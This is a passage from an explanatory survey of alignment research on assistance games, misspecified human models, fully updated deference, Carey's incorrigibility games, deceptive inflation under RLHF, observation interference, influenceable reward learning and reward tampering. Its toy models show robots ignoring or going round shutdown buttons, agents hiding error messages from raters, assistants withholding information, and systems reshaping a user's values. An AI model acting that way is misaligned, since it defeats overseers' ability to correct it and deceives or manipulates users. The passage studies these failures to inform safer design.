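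Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the user loves comfort by 0.8/0.3, and each "no" multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. If the assistant starts with even odds and hears 60 yeses and 40 noes, the odds become

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{60}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{40} \approx 6{,}000$$

to 1. After another 100 answers in the same proportion, they are about 39 million to 1. More evidence makes the assistant more confident, although both of its hypotheses are false.

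With enough answers, the assistant's belief settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. Here that is the 80% hypothesis, with a divergence of 0.10, compared with 0.19 for the 30% one. The two fit equally well when a user accepts about 56% of recommendations, so if a user accepted 55%, the assistant would eventually settle on the 30% hypothesis instead.

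Like any overconfident agent, the assistant now has almost no reason to ask. If booking a luxury hotel is worth 1 to a comfort-loving user and −50 to a frugal one, and the odds are 6,000 to 1 that the user is comfort-loving, asking first would prevent an expected loss of less than 0.01. This calculation leaves out the chance that the hotel is noisy.

### Missing features

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a person who gives orders to a robot that may disobey them. At each step the robot has ten possible actions, each described by ten numbers, or features. The true reward is a weighted sum of these features, as in inverse reward design. The person knows the weights but sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best. The paper measures how much this gains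 over simple obedience:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big]$$

A robot that knew all the relevant features learned to correct the person's mistakes, so $\Delta$ was positive. Adding irrelevant features only slowed its learning. Leaving out relevant features made the robot disobey too often, and $\Delta$ could become negative, meaning blind obedience would have been better. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell reports that after 100 steps the loss from irrelevant features had disappeared, while the robot with missing features was still overruling correct orders. He concludes that such a robot stays suboptimal even with unlimited data.

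For example, suppose the robot describes hotels only by savings and simplicity, and three hotels have the features $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The user wants the middle one because it is quiet, and orders the robot to book it. Whatever weights the robot tries, the middle hotel scores 0 and at least one of the others scores 0 or more. No weights make the middle hotel the single best choice, so the robot books a different one. If the robot's model included quietness, a large enough weight on it would explain the order.

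Some mistakes in the human model are less harmful. Milli and colleagues found that a robot using the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed orders most probable, acts the same whatever reliability $\beta$ it assumes. The orders depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the weights, so a wrong $\beta$ rescales the estimated weights without changing which action scores best. A wrong $\beta$ can change the actions of a robot that averages over its full belief, because it changes how heavily the robot weighs the orders against its prior. With a correct model, however, the robot that averages has the highest expected reward.

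Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that leaving an attribute out of a robot's objective can do unlimited harm. In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can eventually raise one only by lowering another. The robot maximises a fixed proxy that depends on fewer than $L$ attributes.

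The theorem also requires that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level be closed and bounded, which roughly means that going too far in any direction leads to something impossible or bad. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually takes the person's utility below any given level, however low.

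Suppose comfort $x$ and quiet $y$ share a budget, $x + y \leq 0$, and the person's utility is $(1 - e^{-x}) + (1 - e^{-y})$. The proxy rewards only comfort. If the robot starts with both at zero and shifts one unit from quiet to comfort, utility falls from 0 to −1.1. Shifting three units lowers it to −18, and shifting five lowers it to −146. If quiet could not fall below −1, the loss would stop at 1.1.

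The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy covers only the first two. Total utility rises at first, because the system starts with little revenue or engagement, then falls as the system gives up diversity and well-being for small further gains.

Uncertainty about the weights does not solve this problem. Suppose an agent does not know how much its user values comfort compared with savings, and every objective it considers possible ignores quiet. Once it has nothing more to learn, it maximises the mean reward function, which also ignores quiet. The theorem then applies to this mean function just as it would to a proxy that a designer wrote down.

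Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is for the robot to leave the omitted attributes as they are, though it is hard to preserve things that nobody has listed. The other is for the person to update the proxy regularly so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the robot works slowly enough for the person to keep up and does not destroy resources for tiny gains. If the robot might destroy resources this way, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible outcome, but the person still has to know which attributes matter.

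### Preferences and irrationality

Even if the hypothesis space contains every possible objective, the assistant still has to infer a person's objective from their behaviour. People make systematic mistakes, which complicates the inference. Someone who loses at chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be a strong player losing on purpose.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner represents all the person's skills and biases, and turns a reward function into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the assistant already knows $\pi$ and can predict everything the person will do. Even so, every reward function fits the person's behaviour, because there is a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given. Whatever the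 assistant then does, its regret would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

Several absurd explanations of the same behaviour are very simple, so preferring simple explanations helps less here than it does in science.

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The person wants nothing |
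| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Everything the person does is exactly right |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Everything the person does is exactly wrong |
| Reverse of the true planner | Negative of the true reward | The person always aims for the opposite of what they want |

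Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three pairs in the table are among the simplest because they add only a few lines to a description of the policy. The fourth is the true pair with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the true pair.

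The true pair is probably more complex than the first three, because it has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment the paper describes, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include how much of each price reflects this bias, which we can't infer from the prices alone.

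Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. The results about simple pairs also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character. But the reversed pair is a problem even without the conjecture. If an assistant gives equal probability to $R$ and $-R$, its mean reward is zero everywhere, so it has no reason to prefer any action.

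The usual human model has the same symmetry. In a single choice, a person with reward $R$ and $\beta = 2$ behaves exactly like one with reward $-R$ and $\beta = -2$. Designers sensibly rule out the second possibility by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, but the person's choices provide no evidence for that assumption.

### Assumptions, other evidence and inferred biases

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative assumptions, because they concern which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore recommend looking for a minimal set that would let a system learn the rest from data. They think that assuming people are rational apart from random noise is too strong, and that assuming only simplicity is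 too weak.

Other kinds of evidence can help if the assistant makes some assumptions. Suppose an assistant sees someone buy cigarettes every day and thinks it equally likely that they enjoy smoking or that they want to stop but cannot. The person then says they want to stop. If people who want to stop say so 60% of the time and contented smokers say so 10% of the time, the probability that this person wants to stop rises from 50% to 86%. This calculation relies on people usually meaning what they say. If the assistant also allowed for people who always say the opposite, the statement would be weaker evidence.

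An assistant can also watch the person in a task whose goal it knows, such as a game the person is clearly trying to win. The person's mistakes there reveal something about how they plan, which the assistant can use to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. This works only if the person plans in a similar way in both settings.

New situations help even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose that $k$ actions are best under the true goal, and that these are among $m$ actions that are best under another goal. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, one action then cannot make the assistant certain of the true goal. It raises a belief $b$ only to

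$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k(1-b)}$$

With even odds, $k = 1$ and $m = 3$, the limit is 75%. Further independent choices of this kind would raise the belief more. But if $k = m$, the belief never changes, and the assistant has to wait for a situation where the best action differs between the two goals.

A third approach is to infer the person's biases together with their goals. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* suggests an action $a'$ to a person who has already chosen $a$. The better $a'$ looks to the person compared with $a$, the more likely they are to switch, but they may misjudge both actions if they misunderstand the problem. When the person rejects a suggestion, the assistant considers two explanations: they want something else, or they have misjudged the consequences. It can learn which is true by giving advice that people with different goals or biases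 would react to differently.

In simulations of planning a day trip and managing inventory, this assistant produced higher rewards than one that ignored biases. It also did better than systems that first learned the reward and then took over. The paper mentions a 2021 study in which Chan, Critch and Dragan found that biases can make behaviour more informative about a person's reward, but that a wrong model of those biases can lead to poor inferences.

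### Deference that runs out

A robot in the off-switch game that could learn what people want in some other way might defer only until it had learned enough. The LessWrong page *updated deference* describes the general form of this difficulty, which Eliezer Yudkowsky called the problem of fully updated deference. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent is uncertain about its ideal target, and people know something about the target that it does not.
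2. The agent has a reason to let people stop it, because their decision gives it some of that knowledge.
3. It could do better by getting the knowledge from watching people, without giving up control.
4. Once it has learned everything it can, a person's decision to stop it provides no new information.
5. From then on, it expects to do at least as well by acting on its own estimate as by obeying.

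The third step is questionable because people may not realize they object to a plan until an agent is about to carry it out. In that case, the agent has to keep asking. The step is more plausible for a very capable agent that can predict such objections.

The conclusion is harmless if the agent's model is right, because an agent that has learned exactly what people want would usually be making a mistake if it let someone stop it. It becomes a problem when every hypothesis in the model is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a response from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but is not sure which colour that is.

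This AI would have a reason to ask about colours. But if people want paperclips under every hypothesis it considers, no answer could lead it to conclude that they don't. It would treat a protest as evidence about colour or as human error, and once it knew the colour it would have no further use for people's opinions.

### A robot with a sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs small games in which a programming mistake causes a similar failure. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The robot infers $\theta$ from the action the person recommends. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the robot values the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$. The robot does not know that such errors are possible.

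If $\theta$ is 1, the risky action is really worth −50. A faulty robot values it at 54 and takes it whatever the person recommends. This happens in 5% of games. Even if everything goes perfectly in the rest, the expected reward is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 50 = -1.05$$

Carey then lets the person order a shutdown before the harm occurs, and tries several ways to make the robot obey.

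| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does | Can the person expect a positive reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | No |
| Programmers hard-code obedience | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the place where the button works | Goes round it | No |
| Robot also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | No, 0 |
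| Shutting down pays what the robot expected from carrying on, and going round the button has a small penalty | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| The same payment, but going round the button brings a small benefit | Goes round it | No |

The off-switch theorems do not apply here because they assume that the robot draws the right conclusions about the true objective from what it sees. Carey chose the numbers to make the failures clear, so the games do not show how often real systems would fail this way. But they show that uncertainty about $\theta$ does not protect against an error in the formula that contains $\theta$. Carey adds that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar failures.

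### Leaving room for error

One reply is that the robot should also be uncertain about its own formula. Suppose a faulty robot knows that $\theta$ is 1 but gives a probability of 10% to a sign error, and expects the person to give the right order 99% of the time. When the person orders a shutdown, the robot's probability of a sign error rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.92$$

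The expected value of carrying on is then about −41, so the robot obeys. It would ignore the order if its initial probability of a sign error were below about 1.1%.

This protection works because the designer anticipated sign errors. Carey points out that a robot protected against some kinds of error can still resist correction when it has other kinds. To be safe in every case, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

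A designer can instead add a vague hypothesis that covers whatever the others miss. The hotel assistant could assign 1% probability to "something else", under which any acceptance rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and split the rest evenly between its two kinds of user. After 60 yeses and 40 noes, the probability of "something else" would rise to about 99%, because exactly 60 yeses has a probability of about 1% under that hypothesis but only about two in a million under the 80% hypothesis.

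The assistant would then know that its model of the user was wrong, but not that the user wanted quiet. The "something else" hypothesis predicts answers but doesn't specify which hotels are good, so the designer has to decide what the assistant should do in this case. An obvious option is to hand the choice back to the user.

Milli and colleagues propose a test along these lines. The robot first obeys every order for a trial period. For each order, taken alone, it checks whether any weights on its features would have led it to choose the same action. If its features are complete, it should nearly always find such weights. If it often fails, as it did with the middle hotel, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, a robot using this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

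Carey describes an error that passes such a test. Suppose a robot classes two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The person always chooses the good one, so the robot predicts every choice correctly. When the robot starts to act for itself after the trial period, it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders despite its record of perfect agreement.

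Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes. The robot should have no incentive to remove or avoid this module, and a slight incentive to keep it. This is hard to arrange, because in the games a small benefit from bypassing the button was enough to defeat one of the fixes. Carey still thinks a suitable system can feasibly be described within CIRL.

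### Whether a true objective exists

All these replies assume that some reward function describes what the person wants. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that this assumption is itself a commitment about values. The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for these values for an agent to discover.

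Suppose someone cannot choose between a career in music and one in law, and thinks neither is better. A slightly higher salary would improve the law job but would not settle the choice. No utility function can represent these preferences. If neither career is better, the function has to give them equal values, and any increase in the value of law would then make law the better choice. An assistant with the usual human model would see the person hesitate at both salaries and might conclude that they choose unreliably, when in fact the two careers are not comparable.

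A system could avoid a single scale by keeping several objectives and discarding only the options that are worse than another option on all of them. Spizzirri replies that this postpones the problem, because the system must eventually choose one of the remaining options. Choosing requires weights, an arbitrary rule or a person's decision, and asking a person every time is impractical on a large scale.

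Spizzirri also argues that observing what people do cannot establish what they ought to want, and that an AI system may change the meaning of the values its designers gave it. For example, designers may define consent as a user's explicit approval. If an assistant becomes good at winning users' trust, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused. Their approval still meets the designers' definition of consent, but their choices may no longer be independent of the assistant's influence.

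The paper limits its claim to specifications that have stopped changing, and accepts that these are often adequate for narrow tools under outside supervision. It also says it has not proved a solution impossible. Berlin's view is influential but disputed, and many tasks, such as building a house from a blueprint, have an objective that a reward function can describe. The objection is more serious for agents that make broad decisions on people's behalf. An agent in an assistance game keeps learning, but usually within a range of objectives that a designer fixed in advance, so it may be unable to adapt when the relevant concepts change.

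### Where the missing information comes from

Neth objects that a prior over reward functions is presumably as hard to specify as a reward function, and this objection applies even if a true objective exists. Designers also have to choose a hypothesis space and a rule for what counts as evidence, and they may lack the information for those choices too.

The building game has roughly $10^{400}$ possible blueprints. An accurate yes-or-no answer rules out at most half of the probability on average, so an assistant that considered all blueprints equally likely would need at least 1,300 answers to identify the right one. A prior based on the houses people usually build can greatly reduce this number, but most of the information then comes from the prior, which will mislead the assistant about an unusual house.

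Evidence can correct a poor prior, however. If the prior gives the true objective a probability of one in a million, about twenty well-chosen and accurate answers are enough to identify it. So the designer does not need accurate prior probabilities, as long as the true objective is in the hypothesis space and the human model is good enough to interpret the answers.

Some reward hacking also happens mainly because the automatic reward does not use available information, rather than because the information is missing. In Anthropic's desktop tasks with the missing password, almost anyone could have said that the designers did not want the password guessed, but the automatic reward did not take this into account. Better checks could prevent many such failures without a complete account of what people value.

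## Misleading feedback and objectives the agent can change

A person rating an agent's work can judge only what they see. For instance, a user may read a coding assistant's log without knowing which commands produced it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what an agent learns when developers train it on such ratings.

### Looking good and doing well

In their model, a person compares two records of an agent's behaviour, as in RLHF. The person sees some observations, forms a belief $B$ about the full sequence of states $\vec{s}$ behind them, and tends to prefer the record with the higher expected return under that belief. The training method, however, assumes that the person saw everything. Suppose each sequence always produces the same observations, $O(\vec{s})$. With unlimited comparisons, the method then learns, up to a constant,

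$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B\big(\vec{s}\,' \mid O(\vec{s})\big)\, G(\vec{s}\,')$$

where $G$ is the true return. The agent ends up maximising the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, called $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true expected return $J$.

Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the person overestimates the return of policy $\pi$, and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

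$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with the policy that is best by the true return. The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a larger $E^+$ and a larger $J_{\text{obs}}$. It shows overjustification if it has a smaller $E^-$ but a smaller $J$, so it gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. By their Theorem 4.5, if each policy is optimal only by its own standard, the trained one must show at least one of these faults. This follows from the equation because the trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its $E^+$ must be larger, its $E^-$ smaller, or both.

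In one of their examples, an agent can skip a software installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it while hiding any error messages. Suppose success is worth 6, skipping 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If half of all attempts succeed, a normal attempt is worth 0.5 and an attempt with hidden errors is worth 0. A person who sees an empty log can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If they think these equally likely, they value an empty log at −3, so an attempt with hidden errors appears to be worth $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$, more than a normal attempt. Training therefore favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation.

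A more suspicious person causes a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed, and the person believes that 90% of empty logs conceal a failure. Skipping is now the best choice, but the person values its empty log at −5.4. They correctly value a normal attempt at −3.9, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail over skipping.

Developers could correct the training method to account for what the person was able to see. In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a corrected version found it in three, one of them by luck. The correction requires knowing what the person believes after each observation, and even that may not be enough. A success message looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide any errors, so the person's comparisons determine only an average value for the two kinds of success.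 A reward function that greatly overvalues success when the agent has arranged to hide errors can therefore fit every comparison, and an agent that maximised it would hide them. Lang and colleagues prove that when the comparisons leave no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned return.

### Assistants that limit what people see

An agent in an assistance game has no reason to impress a rater, because its reward depends on $\theta$ and on what really happens. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* gives an example in which the best assistant reveals errors. An installation succeeds half the time, and running an experiment afterwards gives a reward of 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. With logging off, the experiment has an expected reward of −0.5, so the person does not run it. If the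 assistant turns logging on, the person can see whether the installation succeeded and run the experiment only if it did, for an expected reward of 0.5.

The paper nevertheless proves that an optimal assistant must sometimes withhold information. It defines an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same reward but give the person more information. If the assistant knows nothing that the person does not, some optimal pair of policies avoids such actions (Theorem 4.2). If the assistant has private information, it may have to interfere to act optimally. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of software versions, only the assistant knows which ones will work, and it cannot send messages. Its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list.

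Each deletion hides a fact, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shortened list which versions work. Theorem 4.7 shows more generally that an optimal assistant's policy, taken as a whole, never has to leave the person less informed, even if single actions do. The assistant also doesn't need the deletions if it can send messages freely.

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the user wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two general-purpose computers and slightly prefers one brand of processor. The assistant will later schedule jobs for the user and needs to know whether they prefer machines built for graphics. It can find out by making one of the computers look like a graphics machine and seeing which one the user picks. The paper proves that in some games, if the user picks whatever looks best at the moment, every optimal pair of policies requires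 this interference, even if the assistant can send messages. The need disappears if the user can send messages too.

The last reason is human error. A person chooses between two program settings. The worse one is worth 0 points, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual lists both values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. Under the usual human model with $\beta = 1$, a reader of the manual earns 3.86 points on average and a reader of the summary earns 3.93. A reader of the summary always expects the better setting to be worth 4, which prevents many mistakes when it is actually worth 1 and causes few when it is worth 7.

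In all these cases the interference raises the person's own expected reward. People also often ask for filtered lists and short summaries. Mislabelling a computer is harder to defend, since the user makes a real choice on false information when the assistant could have asked a question instead. The argument from human error depends on the assistant's estimate of $\beta$. When people chose almost at random in a simulated task with five products, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, which amounted to choosing for them. An assistant that overestimates how randomly its user chooses would therefore have a reason to take over the user's decisions. The paper suggests that future systems could disclose interference and let users override it.

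### Deference when both sides have private information

In the basic off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant to the robot's action, so a robot assisting a rational person can always defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows how this result fails when each side knows something the other does not. In its example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

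| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 expects −1 from running the code and refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees, so always asking is worth 1 on average. The optimal policy is worth $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$, and it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing.

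The assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the user knows. But giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the optimal assistant always asks if the user knows only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking if the user knows the full number. Because it then asks only about the other type, being asked tells the user which type the code is, and the user can use the full version number to judge that code more precisely.

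Letting the assistant describe its code would solve the original problem, because a user who knew both facts would approve only the two good combinations. The assistant would always defer, and the average would rise to 2. The paper proves that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer in this way, but that a limited increase in what it can say sometimes makes it defer less.

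Bypassing the user increases the user's payoff in the game, but the paper cautions that a payoff function may leave out some of what people want, including a wish to keep control. If so, an assistant with private information has an incentive to avoid oversight in the same situations where the user would struggle to notice its mistakes.

### When the objective can change

These games all hold $\theta$ fixed, but people's preferences change, and an agent may influence how they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this with a transition function $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, in which the agent's action can alter $\theta$.

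In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he values this at −100. Once he has seen them he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and for as long as the system keeps showing them he values each further step at 100. Let doing nothing be worth 0. A designer could score the system by Bob's values at each step, $\sum_t R(s_t, a_t; \theta_t)$, or by his initial values, $\sum_t R(s_t, a_t; \theta_0)$. Over ten steps the totals are:

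| Policy | Scored by current values | Scored by initial values |
|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy theories | 0 | 0 |
| Always show them | 800 | −1,000 |

If the system is scored by the values Bob holds at each moment, it does best by changing him. When later rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ and there is no fixed end, this is true whenever $\gamma$ exceeds one half. The system can know Bob's values perfectly and still gain by replacing them with values that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a deterministic setting with two possible sets of values and an irreversible change between them. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than without it, the change is optimal over a long enough period.

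Scoring by initial values protects Bob here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one. This scoring can also change people against their later wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

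An agent that assumes $\theta$ cannot change won't plan to change it, but it will misread changes that do happen. If Bob begins to click on conspiracy theories after seeing some, the agent takes this as evidence that he always wanted them. Putting a changeable $\theta$ in the state would correct the inference, but it would not settle the normative question of which values should count.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers.

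| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old values or lead to later misery |
| The person as they would have been without the system | Rules out improving on that path, and can still reward unwanted influence |
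| The person at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Often permits little except inaction |
| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do, and some influence pays at once |
| One set of values that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Every set of values the person could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

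Each answer either risks influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be very useful. For example, looking only one step ahead does not prevent clickbait, because users click immediately and lose trust later. Under the last answer, the only acceptable policy in Bob's case is to do nothing.

These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often. They also suggest that no formula will settle the matter. The numbers could be exactly the same if the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that Bob hated until he could play, but many people would welcome that influence. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh past and future selves.

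### Learning processes that an agent can steer

Even if the person's values stay the same, an agent may be able to influence what it learns about them. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a learning process by the probability $P(R \mid h)$ that it assigns to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. Otherwise, the expected reward function

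$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and the same holds from any later point in the history.

A stricter property is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the true reward function depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, which the agent can discover but not choose:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

In the paper's example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The banker's reward function assigns 10 to being a banker, and the doctor's assigns 1 to being a doctor. The child can ask either parent, and the type of learning process depends on what the child knows about the parents.

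| What the child knows | Type of process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child does not know on which career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

When the parents agree, asking either one only reveals a fact. When their answers are independent, the child expects an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, but if the parents disagree, its choice of whom to ask decides the career. In the riggable case, the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks the mother.

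Suppose asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove (Theorem 7) that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions, which leaves the structure of the process unchanged, would make an optimal agent behave this way, so an agent with an unriggable process never does.

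Riggable agents may also avoid learning. In a grid-world version, the agent knows that both parents will say "doctor", but until it asks, the learning process treats both careers as equally likely. The agent therefore avoids the parents and collects the banker's money, for a nominal score of 4.9 and a true score of −0.1. Going straight to the doctor's stethoscope would have earned a true score of 0.9. Free information can't have negative value for an agent discovering a fixed objective, but here the answer changes how the agent measures its success.

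An unriggable process can still go wrong if it is influenceable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its objective is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the objective so that it wants its own side to lose. The probability of wanting white to win is one half either way, but the agent reverses the objective because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues show that an unriggable process always has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough.

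A standard assistance game is uninfluenceable, because $\theta$ is a fixed fact and the agent learns about it by Bayes' rule. The agent's new belief, averaged over the possible answers to any question, equals its old one, so it cannot expect to push the belief in a direction it prefers. This protection fails if the system counts any approval as proof of what the person wants, however the agent obtained it. The learning process is then riggable by an agent that can predict the effect of a leading question.

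Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write its own. If the agent is told instead to maximise what the person would have written had nobody switched it on, it learns nothing from a forged message. Such hypothetical answers are hard to define and to work out. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to keep correcting the agent has to accept some of this risk.

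### Corrupted rewards and tampering

The evidence can also mislead an agent that has not tried to influence it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that observes a reward $\hat{R}(s)$ in each state, which may differ from the true reward $\dot{R}(s)$. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. If any pattern of corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. Every policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible policy.

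They then made the problem easier, by assuming that only a few states have corrupt rewards, that most states have fairly high true rewards, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. They compared an ordinary agent, which maximises the observed reward, with one that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. In some environments of this kind, both have a long-run regret per step of

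$$1 - \frac{1}{|S^{\text{risky}}|}$$

where $S^{\text{risky}}$ is the set of states that might be corrupt and 1 is the highest possible reward. With ten such states, the regret is 0.9.

The assistant had no reason to press its own approval button because it knew that doing so made approval meaningless. But an agent that does not know which rewards are corrupt can visit every state, settle on the one that looks best given its prior, and remain wrong forever, because its only evidence about each state comes from that state. This theorem covers the worst case, and an agent with a good prior may do much better.

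More varied evidence helps, such as when the agent can also learn about a state's reward while it is somewhere else, by watching a person choose between two routes. If at most $q$ states give corrupt readings, the agent can find a state's true reward by majority vote among more than $2q$ states from which it can observe that reward (three are enough when $q = 1$), or from a single state that it knows to be safe. When every state meets one of these conditions, the regret per step of the agent that treats rewards as evidence falls to zero. Everitt and colleagues give CIRL as an example of a method with this kind of feedback. But the vote works only for errors that depend on where the agent is, such as a faulty sensor, so it does not correct a person who makes the same mistake everywhere.

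A capable agent might also corrupt its rewards on purpose. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. It describes design principles that remove the incentive for each, and shows that these principles can be combined to remove both incentives.

### Judging an update by present values

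A long-standing proposal against tampering is to have an agent judge every plan by its current reward function. Suppose an agent could rewrite that function to give a reward of 1,000 for standing still. Standing still is worth nothing under the current function, so the agent has no reason to make the change. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns this idea into a training method.

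The agent starts with some experience that contains no reward hacking, and uses it to learn a model of the reward and an estimate of long-run value. It then checks new experiences before learning from them:

1. The agent takes an action and observes the reward and the next state. If the reward is close to what its model predicted, it keeps the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
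3. It simulates the behaviour of both copies and scores them with its present reward model and value estimate.
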